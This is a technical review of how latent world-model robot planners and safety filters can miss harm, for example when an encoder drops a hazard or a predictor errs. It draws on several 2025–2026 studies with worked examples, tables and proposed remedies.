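Merging situations does no damage if the same choice is best in all of them. A robot doesn't need to know whether a bowl is glass or acrylic if a gentle grip works equally well for both. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, prove this condition for controllers that decide how a language model should respond. They also show that checking situations in pairs can miss a conflict. To adapt their example to a robot, suppose there are three routes across a table and one has a glass on it. If the latent doesn't indicate which route has the glass, there are three possible situations. Any two share a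 safe route, but no route is safe in all three. Choosing at random doesn't solve this, because in at least one situation the robot will hit the glass with a probability of one third or more.

### A cup, a glass and two routes

Suppose a robot has to drag a cup across a table to match a goal image, and a wine glass stands in the straight path to the goal. The encoder gives this table the same latent as a table without the glass. Dragging the cup through the glass takes 10 steps, and going around it takes 14. The planner adds a cost of 0.05 per step, for time and power, to the goal cost and the guardrail cost.

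| Plan | Steps | Step cost | Goal cost | Guardrail cost | Total | What happens to the glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | It breaks |
| Around | 14 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | Nothing |

The guardrail correctly assigns zero cost to the straight route when there is no glass on the table. A table with a glass on it has the same latent, so the cost is zero there too. The goal cost does not help either, assuming the latent omits the broken glass as well as the intact one.

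Raising the guardrail's weight λ changes nothing, since λ × 0 is zero. If the guardrail read 1 for the straight route, any weight above 0.20 would make the planner go around. A reading of 0.01 would be enough with a weight above 20. The same problem occurs whenever the guardrail gives both routes the same reading. If it read 0.3 for both, both totals would rise by 0.3λ and the straight route's total would still be 0.20 lower.

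The planner takes the shorter route whether or not it breaks the glass, because nothing penalizes the damage. Going through an obstacle is usually shorter than going around it. A developer who tested the robot only on tables where no glass stood in the way would see no accidents.

A guardrail trained on many such tables could learn the average risk. If a glass blocks the straight route on one in 50 tables with this latent, and breaking it counts as a harm of 1, the guardrail could output 0.02 for the straight route and zero for the detour. A weight above 10 would then make the planner take the detour on all 50 tables, including the 49 where it was unnecessary.

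Mootz, Amani and Akhavian use recorded data to measure how many safe transitions a filter must refuse to avoid harm. Two recordings rarely have exactly the same latent, so they group similar latents and actions into cells. Their "overlap" is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a harmful one. If 180 of 900 safe transitions are in such cells, the overlap is 20 percent, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 180 to avoid accepting any recorded harm. A filter could make finer distinctions within a cell because the latents there can differ, but it can't do so within a fiber, where they are identical.

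### Safety can fall while the latent stays constant

A fiber can also contain a situation that keeps getting worse. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, constructed a system in which true safety falls without limit while the latent and the latent model show nothing wrong. The physical state has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. With one choice of constants, and x₁ held at zero by a control input u of zero, the system is

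$$\dot x_1 = u, \qquad \dot x_2 = 0.5\,x_2, \qquad h = 1 - x_1 - \ell x_2$$

The dots denote rates of change, ℓ is a positive constant, and h is true safety, which is negative when the system is unsafe. If x₂ starts at zero, it stays there, and h is always 1. If it starts slightly higher, so that ℓx₂ = 0.1, it grows exponentially and

$$h(t) = 1 - 0.1\,e^{0.5t}$$

Safety reaches zero when e^(0.5t) = 10, at t = 2 ln 10 ≈ 4.6. A safety score of 1 − z, computed from the latent z = x₁, stays at 1 throughout.

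| Time | Latent | Latent safety score | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −13.84 |

The latent model in this example correctly predicts that the latent changes at the rate u, so its prediction error is always zero. A developer therefore could not use prediction error to detect the harm.

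No monitor that uses only latents and actions can distinguish the safe system from the failing one, because both systems produce identical histories of latents and actions. A longer memory doesn't help here, though it would help a monitor detect speed, which can't be seen in a single sharp frame.

Mootz and colleagues found the same failure in a simulation of a cart on a track that balances a pole. Their encoder kept the pole's angle and its rate of change but dropped the cart's position. They started two runs with the pole at the same angle and the cart at different positions and speeds. Both runs had the same latents and the same prediction errors throughout, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0. The simulated cart has no friction, so its position and speed do not affect how the pole moves. Dropping the position therefore did not make the latent model less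 accurate.

The impossibility result depends on three properties of the dropped quantity: it never affects the latent, it grows by itself, and safety keeps falling as it grows. Changing any one of them makes some protection possible.

If x₂ influenced the latent z, so that z changed at the rate ż = u + cx₂, a monitor could calculate x₂ as (ż − u)/c. If the influence were weak, such as c = 0.01, this calculation would multiply any measurement error in ż by 100. If x₂ shrank instead of growing, its effect on safety would stay within a known range. If its harm leveled off, a designer could allow for the worst case. Mootz and colleagues show this by replacing ℓx₂ with ℓ tanh(x₂), which never exceeds ℓ. Keeping z at or below 1 − ℓ then guarantees safety, even though x₂ is still hidden and growing.

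That last remedy is of limited use on a dinner table. The harm from one broken glass is bounded, but allowing for the worst case would mean treating every table with that latent as if the glass were there. The impossibility result also shows only that a latent cost can miss harm, since its proof constructs one system. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove a more general version. Under some technical conditions, a finite safety margin exists if true safety does not depend on any hidden quantity that grows by itself. If true safety does depend on such a quantity, no continuous latent safety certificate exists.

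### How much a lossy latent can guarantee

When the hidden part is well behaved, a safety guarantee for the latent also holds for the physical system, reduced by two margins. The guarantee uses a barrier φ(z), which is a latent safety score. The controller keeps φ from falling faster than αφ under the latent model, where α is a constant, so the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as φ does.

The first margin covers errors in the latent model. If the model is wrong by at most γ and the barrier's slope is at most L, the barrier's true rate of change is at least −αφ − Lγ. This lower bound is zero at φ = −Lγ/α, so the barrier can't fall below that value. Mootz and colleagues take this margin, σ = Lγ/α, from an earlier analysis, *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025).

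The second margin is their addition. They choose a reference situation x<sub>z</sub> on each fiber and define the fiber defect as

$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\,\big[h(x_z) - h(x)\big]$$

where x ranges over the situations on the fiber that the system can actually reach. The defect is how much less safe the worst of them is than the reference. The transfer bound then follows in three steps:

$$h(x) \;\geq\; h(x_z) - D(z) \;\geq\; \varphi(z) - D(z) \;\geq\; -(\sigma + \bar D)$$

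The first inequality is the definition of the defect. The second holds if the designer has calibrated the barrier so that it never overstates the safety of the reference situation. The third uses the limit on φ from the first margin, with D̄ as the largest defect on any fiber. The final lower bound is negative, so it does not yet guarantee safety. To guarantee safety, the controller has to keep φ(z) at D̄ or higher, and the designer has to check that the limit on how fast the barrier can fall still holds at this stricter boundary.

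In the paper's numerical example, the latent and the barrier value both stay at 0.5, and the latent model is exact. The hidden quantity starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and settles toward 0.5/a, so it can rise higher when a is smaller. The table applies the paper's formula to three values of a.

| a | Largest hidden value | Fiber defect | Barrier | Guaranteed true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
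| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The barrier has the same value in every row, although the last system can become unsafe. Only the defect shows the difference.

Mootz and colleagues also estimated the defect for small neural encoders of the cart and pole. They trained 30 encoders normally and 30 with an extra loss that made the cart's position recoverable. The median defect was 0.803 for the first group and 0.032 for the second, on a scale where safety is 1 at the center of the track and 0 at its edge. The latent model's error would not have revealed this difference, since it was slightly higher on average in the second group. The defect measured how much safety the latent could guarantee. It did not predict accidents, since the cart stayed on the track with 59 of the 60 encoders. These encoders received the physical state directly, and estimating the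 defect also required that state, so the method does not transfer easily to V-JEPA 2, which receives camera images.

### Other routes to a false zero

A planner's cost can also be zero despite harm even when the encoder has preserved information about the glass. The table lists the possible faults in the order information passes through the system.

| Fault | How a test would reveal it |
|---|---|
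| The encoder merges safe and harmful situations | Even strong probes fail on latents of real frames |
| The predictor leaves out the harm | A probe finds the harm in real frames after the accident, but not in the predicted latents |
| Latent distance barely registers the harm | A probe finds the harm in the predicted latents, but the cost hardly changes |
| The cost skips the moment of harm | The cost is high when the tester computes it for the skipped moment |

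### When the predictor gets the future wrong

A guardrail that works perfectly on real frames still fails if the predicted future leaves out the accident. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. When the robot's latent state no longer encodes where the obstacle is, the predicted route can look clear, and the planner may choose it. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that existing driving models rarely predict the collision that actually happened.

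Uncertain outcomes cause a similar problem for planners that consider only one future. In an example from Chowdhury and colleagues, the direct path to a goal takes 10 bursts of action but crosses thin ice, while a detour takes 20. Half the time the agent falls through the ice and loses the whole episode, which lasts 50 bursts. The expected time on the direct path is therefore

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30$$

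so the detour is better. If the single predicted future contains no fall, the planner compares 10 with 20 and crosses the ice.

Searching for low-cost plans makes prediction errors more dangerous, because the planner selects harmful plans whose collisions the predictor misses. Suppose the encoder keeps the wine glass in the cup example, the guardrail correctly reads 1 for any predicted collision, and λ is 1. The planner samples 800 plans, and 400 of them go through the glass. The predictor correctly predicts the collision in 99 percent of those, so 396 plans have a total cost of 1.50. It misses the collision in the other four, which have a total cost of 0.50 each. The best detour has a total cost of 0.70, so the planner ranks those four plans first.

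Running the planner for longer may not help. CEM samples its next plans around those with the lowest predicted cost, so it can find more plans that exploit the same error. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reports this effect in released world models, including LeWorldModel and one built on DINOv2. Longer searches sometimes lowered the predicted cost but made the real outcome worse.

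A missing sensor can also lead to a false prediction. In the rice experiment, the camera could not show whether the opaque bottle held any rice. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), another account of that experiment, reports that the camera-only model predicted a less than 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one.

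### When latent distance misjudges the outcome

The predicted latent can encode the harm and still be close to the goal latent. Suppose one number in the latent is the arm's position in meters, and another is 0.01 if the glass is upright and zero if it is broken. The goal image shows an upright glass. One plan leaves the arm 2 centimeters from its target and the glass intact, so its squared distance from the goal is 0.02² = 0.0004. Another puts the arm exactly on target but breaks the glass, so its squared distance is 0.01² = 0.0001. The planner chooses the second plan because its distance is smaller, even though a probe could recover the state of the glass by multiplying the second number by 100.

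Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*. A direction in the latent contributes, on average, twice its variance to the squared distance between two latents. They show that a linear probe can recover the state of the scene exactly even when the correlation between latent distance and real distance is arbitrarily close to zero. The severity of the problem varies between encoders. Across five simulated tasks, the rank correlation between the two distances ranged from 0.00 to 0.52 for LeWorldModel and from 0.46 to 0.85 for DINO-WM, which uses a DINOv2 encoder.

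Straight-line distance between latents can also mislead when they lie on a curved surface. On a walk along a horseshoe from one tip to the other, the straight-line distance to the starting point first grows, then shrinks. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) argues that LeWorldModel's latents lie on such a surface. In a simple two-room task, latent distance ranked positions accurately when they were within 12 pixels of the goal, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Over the whole area, the correlation was −0.17 for one pair of start and goal. Some places far from the goal had a low cost, and the planner got stuck there.

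Even an accurate measure of physical distance can rank a harmful outcome above a safe one, because it ignores whether the agent can still move. An agent that has fallen through the ice five bursts from the goal counts as closer than a safe agent with 15 bursts left on the detour, even though the fallen agent can no longer reach the goal.

A guardrail based on distance has the same weaknesses. It might raise an alarm whenever a predicted latent comes close to a stored example of broken glass. But the arm's position could affect the raw distance more than the state of the glass does, so the guardrail could miss the same damage with the arm in a different pose.

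### When harm happens on the way

A planner that scores only the final state ignores what happens before it. You et al. list DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel among the systems whose goal cost compares only the last predicted latent with the goal. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that when CEM uses this cost, it ranks plans by that cost alone.

If a robot knocks a glass off the table and then puts the cup in the right place, the final image can match the goal image perfectly. The encoder and predictor may have represented the falling glass correctly, but the planner didn't score the intermediate steps. The goal cost would be zero even with an ideal encoder, because the robot reached the goal.

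Intermediate goals only partly address this. For moving objects, Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2-AC three goal images in sequence: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The robot pursued them for 4, 10 and 4 steps, respectively. This splits up the task, but the cost still measures only resemblance to each image, so it does not change if a glass falls somewhere outside the picture.

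Applying a guardrail to every predicted latent, as LeCun proposed, would catch much more but could still miss brief events between predictions. The DINO-WM and LeWorldModel planners that Tian and colleagues tested predict one latent for every five actions, and each plan covers 25 actions, so a guardrail would check five moments per plan, while the goal cost checks one. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts a latent for every action, but the gripper can move about 13 centimeters in one action. A fingertip could pass from one side of an 8-centimeter-wide hand to the other between frames, and neither frame would show the contact.

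One alternative is to train the guardrail to predict the outcome of the whole movement from the current latent and the action, instead of scoring snapshots. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian label an action unsafe if a failure occurs at any point during the movement, or if the robot's fallback controller could not prevent a failure afterward. The second condition covers a cup left balanced on the edge of the table.

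## Has this been seen in working planners?

This has been seen in working planners, but only in simulation. A study of a ball in a maze is closest to the example of the cup and the glass. The camera shows an obstacle, but the planner's latent barely encodes it, so the planner steers the ball into the obstacle. Harm in that study means the ball touching a wall or the obstacle. In four other studies, the predictor or the latent distance misled a planner, and the only harm was a missed goal. No robot in these studies broke an object or injured anyone.

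### A block missing from the planner's latent

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian used PointMaze, a simulated U-shaped maze in which a planner steers a ball toward a goal image. In each episode, they put an extra block in one of the maze's seven free cells and left it there. The encoder was a small vision transformer trained from scratch. It received two consecutive camera frames of 64 by 64 pixels, along with the ball's position and velocity, and turned them into 192 numbers. The position and velocity contain no information about the block, so the encoder could locate it only from the frames, where it is clearly visible.

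The planner used CEM to bring the predicted final latent close to the goal latent. Each action was a series of five pushes. A safety filter checked every proposed action and braked the ball if it rejected one. The researchers labeled an action hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking afterward.

A further test used 600 generated pairs of scenes to check whether the latent encoded the block. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball position, ball velocity and proposed action. Only the block's cell differed, so the action caused a collision in one scene and was harmless in the other. The typical distance between the two latents of a pair was about 0.00001 times the typical distance between latents from different pairs. A filter with a small classifier trained on these latents made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It refused both scenes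 in 484 pairs, blocking a harmless action, and accepted both in the other 116, allowing a collision.

The two latents were not exactly equal, so the scenes do not strictly share a fiber. A classifier could in principle amplify the tiny difference, but noise in a real camera would probably mask it. The researchers don't report training a probe to locate the block, which would have been a more direct test.

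### How much a filter has to refuse

The researchers sorted the latents into 100 clusters and the actions into nine bins, which gives up to 900 cells. The study's main measure is overlap, the share of safe transitions that fall in the same cell as a hazardous one.

If cell j contains a<sub>j</sub> safe transitions and b<sub>j</sub> hazardous ones, then for any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard,

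$$\text{share of safe transitions refused} \;\geq\; \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \geq 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j} = \text{overlap}$$

A filter that refuses exactly the cells containing a hazard reaches this minimum.

Overlap requires only recorded transitions with labels, unlike the fiber defect from Mootz and colleagues' earlier paper. If safety is a yes-or-no label, the defect is also 1 whenever even one fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe situation, so it cannot rank two imperfect encoders.

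Overlap depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any latent. For the planner's latent, it was 0.96 to 0.97 with 100 clusters and 0.84 to 0.86 with 200. The classifier trained on the planner's latent could make different decisions within a cell, and it refused only 30 percent of safe actions, far fewer than the overlap would suggest. Overlap is therefore better for comparing latents than for predicting how often a real filter will refuse.

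### Three places to use the safety labels

The researchers compared three designs. In the first, they trained the world model without safety labels and used the labels only to train a classifier on its latent. In the second, they added a loss for predicting the labels to the world model's training. In the third, they left the world model unchanged and gave the filter a separate encoder, a small convolutional network that learned from the labels and produced 20 numbers.

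Conformal calibration set the threshold for each design so that the filter should accept about 2 percent of hazards. All figures except the overlap are percentages.

| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0 | 10 | 86 |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
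| Safe actions refused | 30.2 | 31.8 | 16.1 |

All three filters came close to the 2 percent target, but the one on the planner's latent accepted 15.3 percent of the hazards that the block caused. The target is an average over all hazards, most of which involved walls, judging by the figures. The walls are in the same place in every episode, so the ball's position and velocity are enough to avoid them. A household robot's filter could similarly meet its overall target and still miss many of the hands on the table.

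The refusal rates also depend on how easily a small classifier can use its input. The same type of classifier refused 55.6 percent of safe actions when given only the ball's position and velocity. With the planner's latent it refused 30.2 percent, even though that latent added no usable information about the block. With the complete physical state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9 percent, still more than with the separate encoder's latent. Part of that encoder's advantage therefore seems to be that its latent holds the information in a form the classifier can use more easily.

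The researchers then ran the same planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The block cut the ball off from its goal in 41 of them, so the first two columns cover the other 109. The last two cover all 150. All figures are percentages.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Stopped short of it | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 0 | 37 | 11 |
| True physical state | 74 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
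| Planner's latent | 39 | 61 | 1 | 3 |
| Jointly trained latent | 32 | 68 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate safety encoder | 72 | 22 | 6 | 1 |

The filter on the planner's latent reduced collisions with the block from 11 to 3 percent of episodes, although it could not locate the block. It braked so often that the ball rarely arrived. A low accident rate is therefore weak evidence that a filter detects the hazard. The differences in block collisions between the filters are also tiny, since 1 percent of 150 episodes is only one or two episodes.

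With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but more episodes ended at a wall than with the other filters. The calibration does not rule this out, because it used hazards from recordings of random pushes and its guarantee does not cover the actions a planner selects.

### Did the training loss remove the block?

The block stays fixed within an episode, like the background noise that the model encoded instead of the moving dot in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. A bias toward slow features should have favored keeping the block. This world model probably behaved differently because it used a different loss.

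The model comes from *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the usual anti-collapse penalty with a loss for reconstructing actions. A small network must reconstruct all the actions in a short sequence from its first and last latents. It couldn't do this if the encoder mapped everything to the same vector, so the loss also prevents complete collapse.

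Suppose the latent stores the block's position b with weight w. The block doesn't move, so a perfect predictor's error for it is (wb − wb)² = 0, whatever w is. The pushes show up in the ball's motion, so b helps little in reconstructing them. The total loss is therefore about the same whether w is 1 or 0.

In Levy and colleagues' theory, the preference for static features depends on a penalty that requires the latents to vary. Without the penalty, there is little reward for keeping the block. Toso and colleagues' training also includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that do not reduce the loss. This could explain why the difference between paired scenes was so small, though no one has tested it.

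Toso and colleagues proved a guarantee for their action loss in linear systems with sufficiently varied actions. If the network reconstructs the actions perfectly, the encoder keeps every direction in which actions can move the system within the length of the sequence. Otherwise, two action sequences could start from the same state and end in different states that the encoder maps to the same latent. The network would then receive the same two latents for both sequences and could not reconstruct both. No push moves the block, so the theorem does not guarantee that the encoder keeps information about it.

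The dot experiments had already shown this limitation. An encoder trained to infer actions worked well with every kind of background noise, but when the scene contained three dots, it captured only the one the agent controlled. An encoder trained to infer actions also failed to capture the bars in Golf, one of Karmann and colleagues' games.

The loss may not fully explain these results. Joint training rewarded the encoder for detecting the block, but the resulting filter distinguished only 10 percent of the scene pairs. The separate encoder learned from the same labels and did far better. However, it was a convolutional network and the joint model used a transformer, so the architecture may account for some of the gap. The planner's latent and the joint latent also each come from a single training run. A better test would train the same transformer once with a variance penalty and once on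 the safety labels alone.

The usual measure of success would not have revealed the problem, because with this action loss, Toso and colleagues' planner reached the goal in at least nine of ten trials in the maze without the extra block. V-JEPA 2's encoder was trained without any action loss, so the explanation does not apply to it.

### Plans that succeed only in the prediction

The predictor can also cause a planner to choose a bad plan, even when the encoder has kept the information the planner needs. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from images that researchers optimize until a classifier confidently mislabels them. In one example from Wall, a task with two rooms joined by a door, the model predicted that the agent would reach its goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the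 wall.

Researchers tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner, using released versions of LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. In seven of these combinations, the planner's final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that another plan from the same search had solved. On every Wall and Cube problem where they could compare the two plans, the model had given the failing plan a lower cost.

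The predicted cost barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, where 0.5 is chance. Distance to the nearest training example did no better, at 0.47 and 0.46. For nearly all the failing plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real frame would be, so a guardrail that rejects unusual latents would probably have let them through.

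The cause on Wall was a data error. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the recorded images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss looked normal. The planner exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose from 39 to 82 percent.

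They also developed a repair that does not require finding the error. Their round-trip check uses a small network g, trained on real frames, to estimate from two consecutive latents which actions led from one to the other. The planner applies g to its own predictions and adds a penalty when the estimated actions differ from the planned ones:

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{new cost} = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a)$$

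ĉ is the ordinary predicted cost, λ is the weight of the penalty and H is the number of predicted steps. Each step covers five actions, and s(a<sub>t</sub>) is their sum. The check compares sums because the individual actions cannot be recovered from the two latents, since a large push followed by a small one can end in the same place as the reverse. If the planned pushes add up to 10 and the predicted movement fits a sum of 6, that step contributes (6 − 10)² = 16 before averaging.

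The check raised success from 39 to 76 percent on Wall and from 64 to 79 percent on Cube, and added at most 3.1 percent to planning time. When the agent could replan, success on Cube still rose from 70 to 81 percent, but success on Wall barely changed. The check did not reliably help planners that rarely produced adversarial plans, and in one case success fell from 67 to 52 percent.

The check probably wouldn't help with the missing block in the maze. If the latent omits the block, the predicted ball moves through that cell as if it were empty. This movement matches the planned pushes, so the penalty is small even though the real ball would hit the block.

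### When the cost ranks plans wrongly

Singh's small LeWorldModel planned badly even though a probe could read the agent's position from its latents almost perfectly. The predictor did not cause the poor planning either, since its predictions stayed informative 75 steps ahead, three times the planning horizon. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started. This would be expected if latent distance eventually shrinks as real distance grows.

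The latent distance also didn't reflect the wall between the two rooms. For places equally far apart, the squared distance was on average 4 percent smaller when the wall separated them. The network Singh trained to count steps gave estimates 24 percent higher across the wall, because the agent has to detour through the door.

Singh compared four versions of the model, which reached 80, 66, 26 and 14 percent of distant goals. The better a version's latent distance ranked real distances, the more goals it reached. The results only partly support Singh's other conclusion, that versions with less accurate predictions planned better. The least accurate version planned best, but the most accurate one came third, ahead of the weights released by LeWorldModel's developers. Singh reports no prediction error for one version.

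To find where such errors arise, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, repeated failed LeWorldModel runs on Cube from the same simulator starting states, with changes. In one failed run, they had altered only the appearance of the images the planner received. When they restored the original appearance for just the first round of planning, the robot succeeded.

Two other runs used an alternative plan that the planner had considered during its search. The table compares the costs of the failed plan and the successful alternative. The cost of the real outcome is the latent distance between the image at the end of the plan and the goal.

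| Run | Plan | Predicted cost | Cost of the real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Failed, cube 10.00 cm from the goal | Not reported | 207.37 |
| A | Succeeded, cube 1.49 cm from the goal | Not reported | 345.24 |
| B | Failed | 2.87 | 227.16 |
| B | Succeeded | 55.00 | 81.32 |

In run A, the failed plan had the lower cost even when the cost was computed from the real final image, so a perfect predictor would not have fixed the ranking. In run B, costs computed from the real images ranked the plans correctly, but the predictor reversed the order. The failed plan's predicted cost of 2.87 was close to the ideal value of zero, but the cost computed from its real outcome was 79 times as high.

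These cases are hand-picked, but the problem is common. Zeng and colleagues compared each of many Cube frames with one frame from the physically closest quarter of a reference set and one from the farthest quarter. In 45.5 percent of these comparisons, the physically farther frame was at least as close in latent space as the nearer one, versus about 50 percent expected for random latents.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, made the same separation on a larger scale. For each starting state, they executed 300 candidate plans in the simulator and ranked them by predicted cost, by the cost of the real outcome and by physical distance from the goal. For LeWorldModel on the block-pushing task PushT, the rank correlation with physical distance was 0.19 for the predicted cost and 0.63 for the cost of the real outcome. On Reacher, the correlations were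 0.46 and 0.98. The latents of real frames therefore contained much of the ordering, which was lost in prediction. On Cube, both costs were nearly useless in all five types of model tested, including two built on DINOv2 and one Dreamer model.

The study also explains how a model with a low prediction error can still rank plans badly. Let p<sub>j</sub> be the predicted latent for plan j and z<sub>j</sub> the real one, with bars for averages over all K plans. The error splits exactly into two parts:

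$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j \rVert^2 = \underbrace{\lVert \bar p - \bar z \rVert^2}_{\text{shared by all plans}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert (p_j - \bar p) - (z_j - \bar z) \rVert^2}_{\text{differences between plans}}$$

Suppose the latent is a single number, the goal is at 0, and three plans actually end at 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 6, 7 and 8 has a mean squared error of 25, but it ranks the plans correctly because it is off by the same amount on each. A model that predicts 3, 2 and 1 ranks them backward, even though its mean squared error is only about 2.7.

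Min and colleagues found this mismatch in trained models. They tested four types of model on four tasks, with 256 new starting states per task. The shared part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. But in six of those 14, replacing the predicted differences between plans with the real ones improved the ranking more than correcting the shared part did, even though it left more total error. However, in a separate test where the simulator executed the selected plans, correcting the shared part helped LeWorldModel more than replacing the differences did on PushT and Reacher.

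A guardrail may be more sensitive than a goal cost to an error shared by all plans. A goal cost only has to rank the plans, but a guardrail that is zero below a fixed threshold also requires accurate predictions of the danger level. Suppose the threshold is 5 and three plans actually reach 6, 7 and 8. If the predictor gives 2, 3 and 4 instead, it preserves the plans' order and the differences between them, but the guardrail is zero for all three.

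## What puts the missing features back, and what does each remedy require?

A developer can change the encoder, the cost, or the robot's behavior at run time. If the camera never recorded a feature, however, only another sensor can supply it, such as the infrared camera and touch sensors that Kim and colleagues used. The remedies in the table address the other three conditions: that the latent retains the feature, that the cost can read it, and that the predictor preserves it.

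| Remedy | Part it changes | What it needs | Condition it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on safety labels | Encoder | Labeled examples of the failure | Retention, readability |
| Physical-state loss | Encoder, sometimes predictor | Measured positions, angles and speeds | Retention, sometimes preservation |
| Inverse-dynamics loss | Encoder | Recorded actions | Retention of what actions affect |
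| Learned goal cost | Cost | A signal that the robot reached its goal | Readability |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | Run-time behavior | Held-out recordings and a safe fallback | None, but it limits the harm from bad predictions |

### Fine-tuning on safety labels

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders in four simulated environments. It used five pretrained representations, none from a JEPA. Two came from DINOv2: the single vector that summarizes the image (DINO-CLS) and the full set of patch vectors. The others were VC-1, trained to reconstruct masked images; R3M, trained on first-person video with text; and ResNet-50, trained on labeled photographs. For comparison, the researchers also trained two encoders from scratch, one together with a world model (WM-R) and one on the safety task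 alone.

In ManiSkill, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. In the Dubins task, a car seen from above had to steer around two obstacles. In CarGoal, a car with a forward-facing camera had to reach a goal in an arena with hazardous areas. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a car had to follow another without hitting it.

In the first test, failure classification, a small network learned to separate failures from safe frames. The researchers measured the correlation between its output and the true distance to the hazard. Where the simulator gave no distance, they used the failure label instead. The arrows point from the frozen encoder to the fine-tuned one.

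| Representation | ManiSkill | CarGoal | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-CLS | 0.451 → 0.449 | 0.901 → 0.899 | 0.238 → 0.600 |
| DINOv2 patches | 0.770 → 0.617 | 0.923 → 0.927 | 0.305 → 0.314 |
| VC-1 | 0.461 → 0.489 | 0.785 → 0.789 | 0.556 → 0.428 |
| R3M | 0.514 → 0.542 | 0.871 → 0.924 | 0.488 → 0.496 |

With fine-tuning, ResNet-50 improved from 0.451 to 0.620 in ManiSkill. In the Dubins task, DINO-CLS, VC-1, R3M and ResNet-50 all had correlations of about 0.96 or higher when frozen, and fine-tuning lowered them slightly. Fine-tuning therefore had no consistent effect on classification.

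It had a much clearer effect on collisions. The safety filters worked much like the one in the wax experiment, with a critic trained to estimate the safety margin from a latent and an action. The table gives the average number of time steps the robot spent in a failure state per episode, over 50 episodes. This test did not include CARLA.

| Representation | ManiSkill | Dubins | CarGoal | CarGoal success (%) |
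|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.06 | 100 |
| DINO-CLS | 1.28 → 0.42 | 4.96 → 0.60 | 48.62 → 30.68 | 44 → 26 |
| DINOv2 patches | 3.52 → 4.62 | 9.80 → 2.58 | 57.70 → 35.78 | 20 → 26 |
| VC-1 | 4.76 → 1.74 | 8.92 → 7.26 | 53.48 → 19.40 | 38 → 24 |
| R3M | 1.88 → 0.44 | 8.44 → 7.90 | 73.42 → 48.52 | 86 → 32 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.40 → 5.30 | 8.76 → 5.50 | 54.82 → 19.74 | 42 → 20 |
| WM-R | 3.82 → 8.10 | 4.66 → 4.50 | 48.26 → 35.70 | 32 → 6 |
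| Safety task only | 2.82 | 5.96 | 36.04 | 28 |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In CarGoal, where the car always reached its goal without a filter, fine-tuning also made most of the filters so conservative that the car reached its goal less often.

In the Dubins task, four of the five frozen pretrained representations led to more violations than having no filter at all, although a small classifier could read the distance to the obstacles almost perfectly from at least three of those four. The latents contained the feature, but the critic trained on them did not use it well. Fine-tuning therefore probably made the feature easier for the critic to use rather than restoring missing information. In CARLA, the frozen DINO-CLS vector may have lacked information about the other car, but a low correlation can also mean that the classifier was too weak.

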